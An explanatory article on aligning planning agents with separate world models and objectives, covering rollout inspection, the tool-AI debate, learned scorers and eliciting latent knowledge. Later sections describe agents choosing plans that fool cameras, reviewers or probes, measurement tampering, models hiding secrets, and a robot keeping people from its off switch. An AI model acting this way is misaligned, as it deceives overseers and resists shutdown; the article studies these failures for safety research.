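# Alignment of AI agents with separate world models and objectives

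## What is an agent with a separate world model and objective?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that operates a web browser. Some agents divide this work among separate parts. A world model predicts how the world will change if the agent takes a given action. An objective scores the predicted results, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted results score well. Researchers disagree about whether this division makes an agent easier or harder to align with what people want.

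The idea dates back to at least 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that living things survive by holding "working models" of the world in their minds and trying actions out on them first (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*). Control engineers have long planned with equations of motion in much the same way, and Yann LeCun built his 2022 design for autonomous machines around the separation of world model and objective. More recently, neural networks have learned the world model, and often the objective as well, from data.

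The vocabulary comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scores. A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, and an *action* is anything the agent can do to change it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a *policy* as a mapping from the agent's task and what it has observed so far to an action. As the term is used here, a policy does not search when it acts, at least as far as its design shows. The objective is called *reward* when the agent maximizes it and *cost* when the agent minimizes it, and flipping the sign turns one into the other. "World model" is the most loosely defined of these terms. The Shanghai team finds no consensus on what it means, and some researchers apply it to any system that generates plausible video. In the narrower sense that matters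 for planning, a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.

A robot has camera images of the world, not direct access to its state. A trained encoder turns these images into a *latent state*, a vector or set of vectors that represents the situation, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), whose world model controls a real robot arm, each camera frame becomes a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. None of these numbers is labelled "cup" or "gripper", and Zhu cautions that latent states need not correspond one-to-one with real states.

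### Planning

Write $s_0$ for the present state, $f$ for the world model and $c$ for the cost. The planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(\hat s_t), \qquad \text{where } \hat s_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \text{ and } \hat s_0 = s_0.$$

The hats mark predictions. The world model predicts the first state from the present one, uses that prediction to predict the second, and so on up to the *horizon* $H$. This chain of predicted states is called a *rollout*. The objective assigns a penalty to each state in it, and the planner picks the action sequence with the smallest total. Some designs also penalize actions, for example for the energy they use. *V-JEPA 2* penalizes only the last predicted state, by its distance from the latent state of a photograph of the goal.

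For example, suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel down a hallway with a vase on the floor. Plan A goes around the vase and takes 20 seconds. Plan B goes straight through, takes 12 seconds and breaks the vase. Each step lasts one second, and the cost is 1 per step until delivery, plus 30 if the vase breaks. If the robot's predictions are correct, plan A has a cost of 20 and plan B has a cost of 12 + 30 = 42, so the robot goes around. Without the vase term, plan B's cost falls to 12 while plan A's stays at 20, so the robot drives through the vase.

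The penalty of 30 means the planner will accept up to 30 seconds of delay to save the vase. The detour in this hallway takes only 8 seconds longer, so any penalty above 8 would have protected the vase. A penalty of 5 would not have, even though the designers had remembered to include the vase in the objective.

Planning all the way to the end of a task is often impractical. With a horizon of 10 seconds and no vase term, plans A and B both have a cost of 10, so the robot has no basis for choosing between them. It can then use a *critic*, a trained module that estimates the remaining costs or rewards from a single state. Here a good critic would add 10 to the cost of plan A and 2 to the cost of plan B.

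Many current planners use the *cross-entropy method* because there are far too many possible action sequences to try them all. The planner draws a few hundred action sequences from a bell curve, uses the world model to produce a rollout for each, and keeps the few that score best on the objective. It then moves the centre of the curve to the average of those sequences, adjusts its width to their spread, and draws again. After some rounds it returns the centre of the curve as its plan. In one standard configuration, the planner draws 300 five-step sequences in each of 30 rounds, so a single plan takes 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 calls to the world model (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026, *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*).

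Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so an agent rarely carries out a whole plan without checking its progress. Under *model predictive control*, it executes the first action, observes the result, and plans again. *V-JEPA 2* combined this with the cross-entropy method on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and the arms came within 4 centimetres of their target positions. Replanning lets the delivery robot steer around a trolley that someone leaves in the hallway during the trip, but it cannot undo damage such as a broken vase.

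### Where a failure can lie

A world model is descriptive because it predicts what will happen, rightly or wrongly, while an objective is normative because it determines which outcomes count as good. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a descriptive world model from a normative planner and warn that treating the two as one hides where a failure began. Their planner includes the objective it optimizes. It helps to separate that objective from the search procedure, because the search can fail even when the objective is right.

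If the delivery robot breaks the vase, the fault may lie in its world model, its objective, or its search. The world model may have underestimated the risk. If it gives the vase a probability $p$ of breaking under plan B, the plan's expected cost is $12 + 30p$, which is below plan A's cost of 20 whenever $p$ is less than about 27%. An estimate of 20% would therefore lead the robot to choose plan B even though the objective penalizes breaking the vase. Alternatively, the designers may have left the vase out of the objective. Or the planner may have considered only plan B and a 50-second detour through the next corridor, missed plan A, and chosen plan B for its lower expected cost. These faults need different fixes, even though the broken vase looks the same in each case.

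Experimenters have found each kind of fault in real planners. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the planner's own cost function to score known solutions to its tasks. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the planner failed 20 of 64 tasks in one test. In 17 of those failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 of the planner's recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. *IMWM* (2026) also suggests that search can be the problem, since replacing the learned world model with the true simulator, with everything else unchanged, barely improved the planner.

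On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues found that the problem was in the world model's predictions rather than the objective. They measured how well the objective, a cost function, distinguished successful outcomes from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on the images that the simulator actually reached, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, on the world model's predictions of those images.

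The objective can also be the only faulty part. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a planner that had to reach distant points in a toy world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner's objective was to minimize distance to the goal in latent space, but beyond a certain range, that distance shrank as the agent moved away from the goal. Replacing the objective, without retraining the encoder or the world model, raised the number of goals reached from 13 of 50 to 49 of 50.

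Singh's result comes from one toy environment. The diagnosis in *Search or Scoring?* relied on a simulator that could restart from the same state hundreds of times, which is impossible in a real hallway. Still, these experiments were possible only because each part could be tested or swapped while the others stayed fixed.

### Degrees of separation

An *explicit planner* is an agent whose search, world model and objective are distinct parts that its designers can identify. The planners described so far all fit, since they use the world model and the objective when they make a decision. The search can be learned and still be distinct from the other two parts. For example, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a neural network to improve action plans step by step. It needed 9 rollouts per decision, while the strongest competing method used 9,000.

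Other agents use the world model only in training, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls *background planning*. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes one such agent, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play and then practised inside its own world model. A learned reward scored the imagined states, a critic estimated the reward that would follow the end of each rollout, and training adjusted the policy to raise the total. Once training ends, the policy picks actions without comparing rollouts.

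Dreamer 4 also shows that a world model and an objective can be separate within a single network. One large network contains the world model, the policy, the reward and the critic. It blocks information about the task from reaching the predictions directly, so the task can influence a predicted future only through the agent's actions. One practical reason to want this barrier is that, according to *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), training prediction and action together may push a model toward overly optimistic futures, which its policy then exploits.

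A designer can also replace the planning search with a fast policy. Nguyen and colleagues kept a trained encoder, discarded the search, and trained a small network to choose the next action from the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the time remaining. It matched or beat the cross-entropy method in seven of eight comparisons, using less than a hundredth of the computation per decision. Their network learned from recorded demonstrations, but a designer could train a similar network on a planner's choices instead. Either way, the finished agent still receives a goal, but it doesn't produce a predicted future that people could inspect before it acts.

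Language-model agents often have no marked boundary between world model and policy. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and Zhu points out that in a transcript of alternating observations and actions, that piece is sometimes what the world did and sometimes what the agent did. The same training teaches both world modelling and policy. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) does this deliberately, using one set of parameters to predict the results of actions and to choose them. Some language agents do keep the parts separate. WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent that *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists among its comparisons, still has a policy, a world model and an evaluator when deployed. Agents with no visible planner may still do some planning inside the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World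 Models*, recommend classifying such hybrids by which function depends on which, because the visible modules can be misleading.

### Alignment, hopes and fears

An agent is *aligned* to the extent that what it does matches what the people it acts for want, including wants that nobody wrote down. Misalignment differs from incompetence, such as a delivery robot getting lost. The robot without a vase term predicts accurately, searches well and minimizes its written cost, but it is misaligned because its written objective differs from the intended one. A plan's *true return* is what it achieves by the intended objective once the agent carries it out. For that robot, the written cost is 12 and the true cost is 42. The cost a planner computes can also differ from the true cost when the written objective is perfect, if the world model predicts the wrong outcomes, so aligning a planner takes more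 than writing down the right objective.

People who favour the separation hope it will make agents easier to inspect. If an agent predicts consequences before it acts, someone can look at those predictions and stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out. They also hope that a bad objective will be easy to replace without changing the world model, as in Singh's two rooms. One fear is that a planner searching through thousands of futures will tend to find those that score too well because of errors in the world model or the objective. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that longer searches can end in plans of this kind. Another fear is that the search will lead the agent to seek power. If someone switches off a delivery robot halfway, it never delivers its parcel and keeps incurring a penalty of 1 per second, so a capable enough planner could score better by keeping people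 away from the switch. The same reasoning applies to a great many objectives that never mention switches.

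## How can people inspect the consequences an agent predicts for its plans?

Inspecting a planner's predictions before it acts takes four steps. The planner proposes one or more action sequences, and the world model produces a rollout for each. Another module turns the rollout into a form people can understand, such as a video or a sentence. Then a person, or a second model used in place of a person, approves the plan, rejects it, or gives feedback that shapes the next attempt.

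In the earlier example, the delivery robot's designers left the vase out of its objective, but an accurate world model still predicts that driving straight down the hallway will break it. Someone who watches the rollout as a video can see the broken vase and reject the plan. Inspection can therefore catch an omission the designers never noticed, as long as the prediction is right and the video shows the vase.

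### What each kind of world model can show

Video models are the easiest to inspect because their predictions are already pictures, although Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide physical errors. Some driving systems instead predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. A person can use this prediction to check whether the car's path stays clear, but it will not include objects the system failed to detect.

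People need a decoder to read a latent state. A decoder is a network that turns the state back into an image or some other readable form. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, designers can decode a single internal model into pixels, state vectors or proposed actions. The decoder uses only the latent state, so a poor reconstruction is a good clue to what information the state has lost.

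World models that predict only value reveal almost nothing about a plan's consequences. MuZero, a game-playing program, predicts the rewards, values and promising moves that its search needs, and never reconstructs what it observes. A person could see that one plan scores higher than another, but not what would happen under either. Adding a decoder afterwards might not help much, because training does little to make such a model keep facts that don't affect the score. If a delivery robot's objective has no term for vases, people need inspection to catch plans that would break one, but this kind of world model might not represent the vase at all.

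Like Dreamer 4, the robot policy in *DreamFormer* (2026) uses its world model only in training, so it produces no rollout to inspect when it acts. Other robot models predict video and actions together, so people can watch the predicted video. But *RxBrain* (2026) points out that these models do not naturally let people inspect the imagined scene in words or check whether it meets a goal.

### The tool AI exchange

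In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that highly capable AI should normally display its plans and leave people to act on them. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

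Karnofsky called such a program a tool. A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter, then presents the calculation to the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of tools with a program that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would show both plans to a person, who could choose the cures.

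Karnofsky expected a tool to offer "transparent views" into its reasoning and predictions, and to let people test an objective before they gave it to an agent. He saw no reason to expect deception, since a tool isn't instructed to maximize anything by influencing the user. One objection was that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and explain what further data would improve its answer.

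Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a program recommends a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If designers required plans that users understand, the program would have to choose explanations by their effect on the user's mind. If it scored explanations only by the outcomes they led to, a false forecast that led the user to a high-scoring outcome could score higher than a true one. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that contained the proposal, Yudkowsky wrote that getting the mathematics right for a tool "isn't much easier", though he did not deny that tools might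 be somewhat safer.

The strength of these objections depends on the kind of plan. A decoder that has learned to reproduce camera images doesn't select them for their effect on the viewer, and anyone can see a vase break in a video. It is much harder to judge from a video whether a drug design or a business strategy is sound.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) moved inspection earlier, before the agent has any plan to carry out. In its method, ReQueST, a user labels imagined behaviour, and the labels train a *learned scorer*, an objective that comes from data instead of a programmer's formula. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to do something dangerous, such as driving off a cliff, to discover the penalty for it. ReQueST was meant to teach the agent what is dangerous without the agent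 having to do it.

ReQueST first trains a world model on recorded behaviour. It then searches for an imagined trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ estimates how informative the user's labels would be, $p$ is the likelihood of the trajectory under the trained model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism. When $\lambda$ is zero, the search can produce impossible scenes that users cannot interpret. When $\lambda$ is very high, the search may never reach the unusual cases that matter. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the scorer trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent then plans with the scorer as its objective.

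The researchers used four versions of $J$, each of which produces a different kind of query:

- Trajectories on which several copies of the scorer disagree, so that a label is likely to change its predictions.
- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can spot bad behaviour that the scorer mistakes for good.
- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which supply more examples of danger.
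- Trajectories unlike any that the user has already labelled.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. ReQueST's scorer recognized 100% of unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, while agents that learned from labels on real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The task favoured ReQueST by design, because real behaviour in training would rarely reach the trap. The users were programs that always gave the correct label, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge imagined scenes.

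*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with people. The agent had a first-person view of a 3D arena and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another, it had to avoid two red blocks because the distance between them determined the reward signal.

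Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, and the researchers used the recordings to train a world model that predicts images. A contractor watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each with the mouse, positive near an apple and negative near a hazard. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from a search for very high or very low predicted reward.

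In the arena without walls, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learner, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. In the arena with the blocks, only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high.

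The contractor's curves were an incomplete objective because they rewarded being close to an apple, which made walking up to one and staying there the best plan. The researchers had to add a handwritten bonus for eating the apple. No one inspected the finished agent's plans. The agent compared 128 rollouts at a time, and its safety depended on the scorer generalizing from 700 clips. The method also assumes that people can recognize an unsafe state and, to some extent, that there is some warning before harm occurs, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor could drop it with almost no warning.

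### Judging robots in generated video

Video models are now good enough for people to judge a real robot's behaviour inside them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, given the current view and a sequence of movements. Inside this model, the team ran eight versions of a robot policy, which turns images and instructions into movements. The video model was not part of the policies. People can therefore use an outside world model to inspect an agent that has none of its own, so wanting to inspect predictions is not by itself a reason to build one into the agent. Wang and colleagues note that the value of such a test depends partly on how independent the model is of the system being tested.

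The main test used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. People marked eight-second generated videos as successes or failures, and the team compared these verdicts with real trials, running more than 1,600 trials across the whole study. The video verdicts gave an accurate ranking of the eight policies, but the predicted success rates were lower than those the robots achieved. A developer could therefore use the videos to choose the better policy, but not to estimate how often it will succeed.

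The team also edited the scenes to add coloured cloths, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects to pick up, then built matching scenes in the real world. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The team also measured how badly the videos misordered the changes by difficulty. For each change, it compared the real success rate with that of every other change the videos had ranked on the wrong side of it, and recorded the largest difference, or zero if there were no such errors. The average was 6 percentage points. Both figures are based on only a handful of conditions. The videos could also show why a policy failed, as when a robot told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl reached for a banana instead.

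To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated scenes with hazards in them. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team saw the same unsafe behaviour when it recreated these scenes with real props. It reports no detection rate, so it is unclear how many hazards the videos would miss. The model also makes visible errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere in one video.

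### Letting a second model judge

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can judge the predicted outcomes of plans. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system that does this for a robot arm. A policy generates 100 action plans, which the system sorts into six groups. A world model predicts a series of latent states for each group. The vision-language model reads these latent states directly and describes each outcome in words, such as the gripper taking a cup by its handle. It then picks the plan whose outcome best fits the instruction.

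FOREWARN's descriptions were correct 82% of the time. When the researchers decoded the predictions into images and gave them to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, its descriptions were correct 35% of the time. With real images of what happened, GPT-4o still reached only 52%, so poor predictions explain just part of the gap. The comparison doesn't show that latent states are easier to read than pictures, because the researchers had trained FOREWARN's vision-language model, but not GPT-4o, on handwritten descriptions of these tasks.

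Choosing among the six outcomes raised success from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for picking up a bag of chips, and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl, with 20 trials of each. Putting the outcomes into words also made it easier to change what the robot should aim for. When the researchers changed the instructions, for example by saying that the cup's handle was oily, FOREWARN still succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials, compared with 30% to 50% for the policy alone. A classifier that judged the latent states without words matched FOREWARN on the original instructions but succeeded in only 0% to 20% of trials on the new ones.

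*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose plans and a learned scorer to judge them. For each of three proposals, a world model predicts the resulting latent states. The scorer estimates whether the last state meets the goal and checks that the states follow plausibly from one another. If no plan passes, GPT-4o can try again up to twice. If those attempts also fail, the robot carries out an unapproved plan. In 60 trials of arranging blocks, the system succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% when the robot followed GPT-4o's first plan.

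Better plans explain only a small part of that improvement. GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93.3% of trials, and checking raised this to 100%. The rest of the gain came from fewer errors in grasping and placing, even though both versions used the same low-level skills. The approved plans may have been easier to carry out, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

Eze and Crick also tested the judgments without moving the robot. They simulated every valid plan for 42 real scenes to find out which would work, then asked the system to rank them. It put a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes when given the camera image, and in 97.6% when given a matching simulated image instead. Chance was about 6%. With a weaker world model, the figures fell to 23.8% and 71.4%. On the robot, plans approved using the weaker model succeeded 59% of the time and unapproved plans 67%, so approval was a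 poor predictor of whether a plan would work.

### Time and attention

The cross-entropy planner described earlier uses 9,000 rollouts to make one plan. If each were an eight-second video, watching them all would take 20 hours. A person could watch only a few top-ranked rollouts, and even that is too slow for a robot that replans every second. Evaluating a policy before release requires much less viewing. Testing Google DeepMind's eight policies in all 80 test cases, with one eight-second video per test, would produce about 85 minutes of footage. The verdicts would remain useful for as long as the robot's work resembled the tests.

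Detailed feedback takes more effort. Rahtz and colleagues needed 160 person-hours of exploration and 10 person-hours of judging. They estimate that each curve took about 90 seconds, though their totals suggest closer to 50. Each clip showed less than a second of play. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 curves. The researchers describe the contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness from delays in the interface.

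Automated judges reduce how much people have to review, but they still slow the robot down. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan. Verify2Act takes 24 seconds per planning call, compared with 3.4 seconds for GPT-4o alone. These delays give designers a reason to skip the predictions altogether. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) cites evidence that robot models benefit mostly from training on video rather than from generating it when they act. Its design switches between predicting a future and going straight to an action, so people have fewer predictions to inspect.

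People raised the same economic concern about tool AI. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise people will be less capable and less valuable than systems that act, and *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisits this claim. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described routinely turning tools into agents on a small scale, by writing a program that answers a question and, once it is reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added that learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors, and that the programs still produced surprises.

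## What can a predicted future hide from the person inspecting it?

Suppose a delivery robot's world model accurately predicts what a camera on the hallway wall will record, and a person watches the predicted video before approving each plan. In one plan, the robot covers the camera with a photograph of the hallway and then breaks a vase there. The predicted video correctly shows what the camera will record, which is the photograph with the vase intact, so the person approves the plan.

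### A diamond and a fooled camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center studied this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a learned scorer imitates their judgments, and a planner searches for actions whose videos score well. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to rely on the video.

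Some of those sequences tamper with the camera or let a thief swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted video still shows a diamond in place, so people approve the sequence. But the world model could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the trick somewhere in its latent state. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering in this sense, and they call getting it to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*. Decoding the latent state into images doesn't help, because the images show the same false picture. More cameras would make the trick harder, but the owners would have to keep adding safeguards as their own security system found ways around them.

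A natural remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra network that reads the latent state and answers questions in words. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they have to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. The *direct translator* finds the part of the latent state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Their answers to "Is the diamond still in the room?" would be as follows:

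| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief in full view | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a flawless fake image | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answer. If people mislabel some cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

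Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two versions of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, as long as the method does not favour some equally capable agents over others. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internals as well as its behaviour.

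### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case where it produces a bad reporter. A method that loses this game might still work in practice, but that would depend on what the world model happened to learn.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while the viewers check three others and notice nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the viewers will give a wrong answer, and training will penalize it.

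The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all hundred weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels except when the world model is also wrong about the trick, and the direct translator fails in those cases too. If the planner later finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the thorough person would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

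Another proposal uses the order of the world model's computation. The model may compute that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show afterwards. The direct translator can answer at that point, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video. Training could therefore penalize a reporter for relying on later stages of the world model's computation and for doing a lot of computation of its own.

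To defeat this, the breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe can therefore answer earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty may favour the wrong reporter.

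Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for every such case. More than four years later, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution either. Their proofs also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which removes part of the difficulty.

### Outside the frame and beyond judgment

A video can also mislead even when nobody has tampered with the camera. The delivery robot might scrape a pipe outside the picture, or loosen a shelf that falls an hour after the rollout ends. A wider view or a longer rollout would reveal such damage, but would not expose a perfect fake diamond.

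A reporter can reveal events outside the frame only if the latent state represents them. Training favors representing an event when it affects something the world model has to predict. If water leaks into a room that no sensor ever observes, the latent state may not represent the leak, and then no reporter could recover it.

In other cases, the person can see all the evidence but can't interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator receives the same measurements as the drone but sees only a meaningless cloud of points, while the drone's AI may infer the shapes of nearby objects from them.

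Computer code poses the same difficulty. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Anyone who reads this function can spot the error, but an expert could miss a similar error in a large program even with access to all of its code.

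### Plans that look good to the judge

Even a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes can approve mostly bad plans, because the planner selects which plans to propose. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and wrongly approves only 1 in 1,000 bad ones. A learned scorer copies these judgments exactly, and the planner uses it to evaluate 9,000 plans for protecting the diamond. If 90 of the plans work, about 9 of the remaining 8,910 will pass by mistake. A planner that picks at random from the approved plans then has about a 9% chance of picking a bad one.

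Now suppose a more skilled thief arrives, and only one of the 9,000 plans works. The reviewer is as accurate as before and still passes about 9 bad plans, so the chance of picking a bad one rises to 90%.

The odds are worse if deceptive plans look better than honest ones. A video of the vault fighting off a thief may include some alarming moments, while a fake image of an untouched diamond looks perfect. If the planner always picks the plan with the highest score, a single deceptive plan of this kind is enough. When a share $p$ of possible plans is deceptive in this way and the planner draws $N$ plans independently, the chance that it finds at least one is

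$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A planner can come across deceptive plans without trying to deceive anyone. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 plans and 99.99% for 9,000 plans. To bring the chance for 9,000 plans down to 9%, the share of deceptive plans would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that plans are drawn independently, but the cross-entropy method concentrates on whatever has scored well so far, so one deceptive plan with a high score can lead it to many similar ones.

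### Measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues turned the diamond story into an experiment. They define *measurement tampering* as an AI system manipulating several measurements so that it appears to have achieved the desired outcome. Agents that fool their own sensors to raise their score are a closely related problem. In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. Lines of code written for a robber and a protector change the list. The program then measures the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and prints a description of the vault's contents. In a fake success, a rock of the same hardness has replaced the diamond, and altered code produces the right shine and description.

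The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to determine from the models' internals whether the diamond was really there. They had reliable labels only for simple programs without tampering.

One of their methods used failed tampering. If the hardness measurement indicates a diamond but the printed description doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to detect such disagreements, hoping it would also detect successful tampering.

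On the diamond dataset, four methods, including this one, beat the simple baselines. The same probe did best on a set of stories in which some AI systems with profit targets forged bank records, but was far from perfect. On a dataset about whether short programs were correct, no method beat the simplest baselines.

The researchers created the tampering in these datasets themselves, and nothing in the experiment searched for tampering that the probes would miss. A planner whose objective included a probe's output would search for such tampering, because it would favour plans that fool the probe just as it favours plans that fool a person.

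### Reading a model's activations

Most recent attempts to recover hidden knowledge use language models. Their *activations*, the internal numbers they compute while processing text, serve as a latent state. Researchers have trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that linear probes could recover the right answers from these models' activations. This shows that a model that gives false answers can still contain the correct ones, although a probe can recover answers only to the kind of question its designers chose in advance.

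An *activation oracle* is more flexible. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, such as predicting nearby text or judging whether a statement was true. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to use a secret while refusing to reveal it, taken from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025).

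Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word only 21% of the time, though this was an improvement on 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Other models followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A much simpler method that doesn't use activations also works well on these models. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results by starting a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model finish it.

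Oracles also make things up and give vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways and found only marginal gains in capability. The confidence an oracle expresses may not help people spot its mistakes, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026). A fine-tuned oracle can also have a blind spot for a concept that the activations contain, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). So if someone asks an oracle about tampering and it answers "no", they can't conclude that the model has no information about tampering.

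A correct answer can also mislead the person inspecting the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text answered questions about features of that text as well as, or better than, tools that put activations into words. Such a tool could therefore succeed by reconstructing the input from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. A tool that does this resembles the human simulator, because its answers reflect what an outside observer would conclude from the same input.

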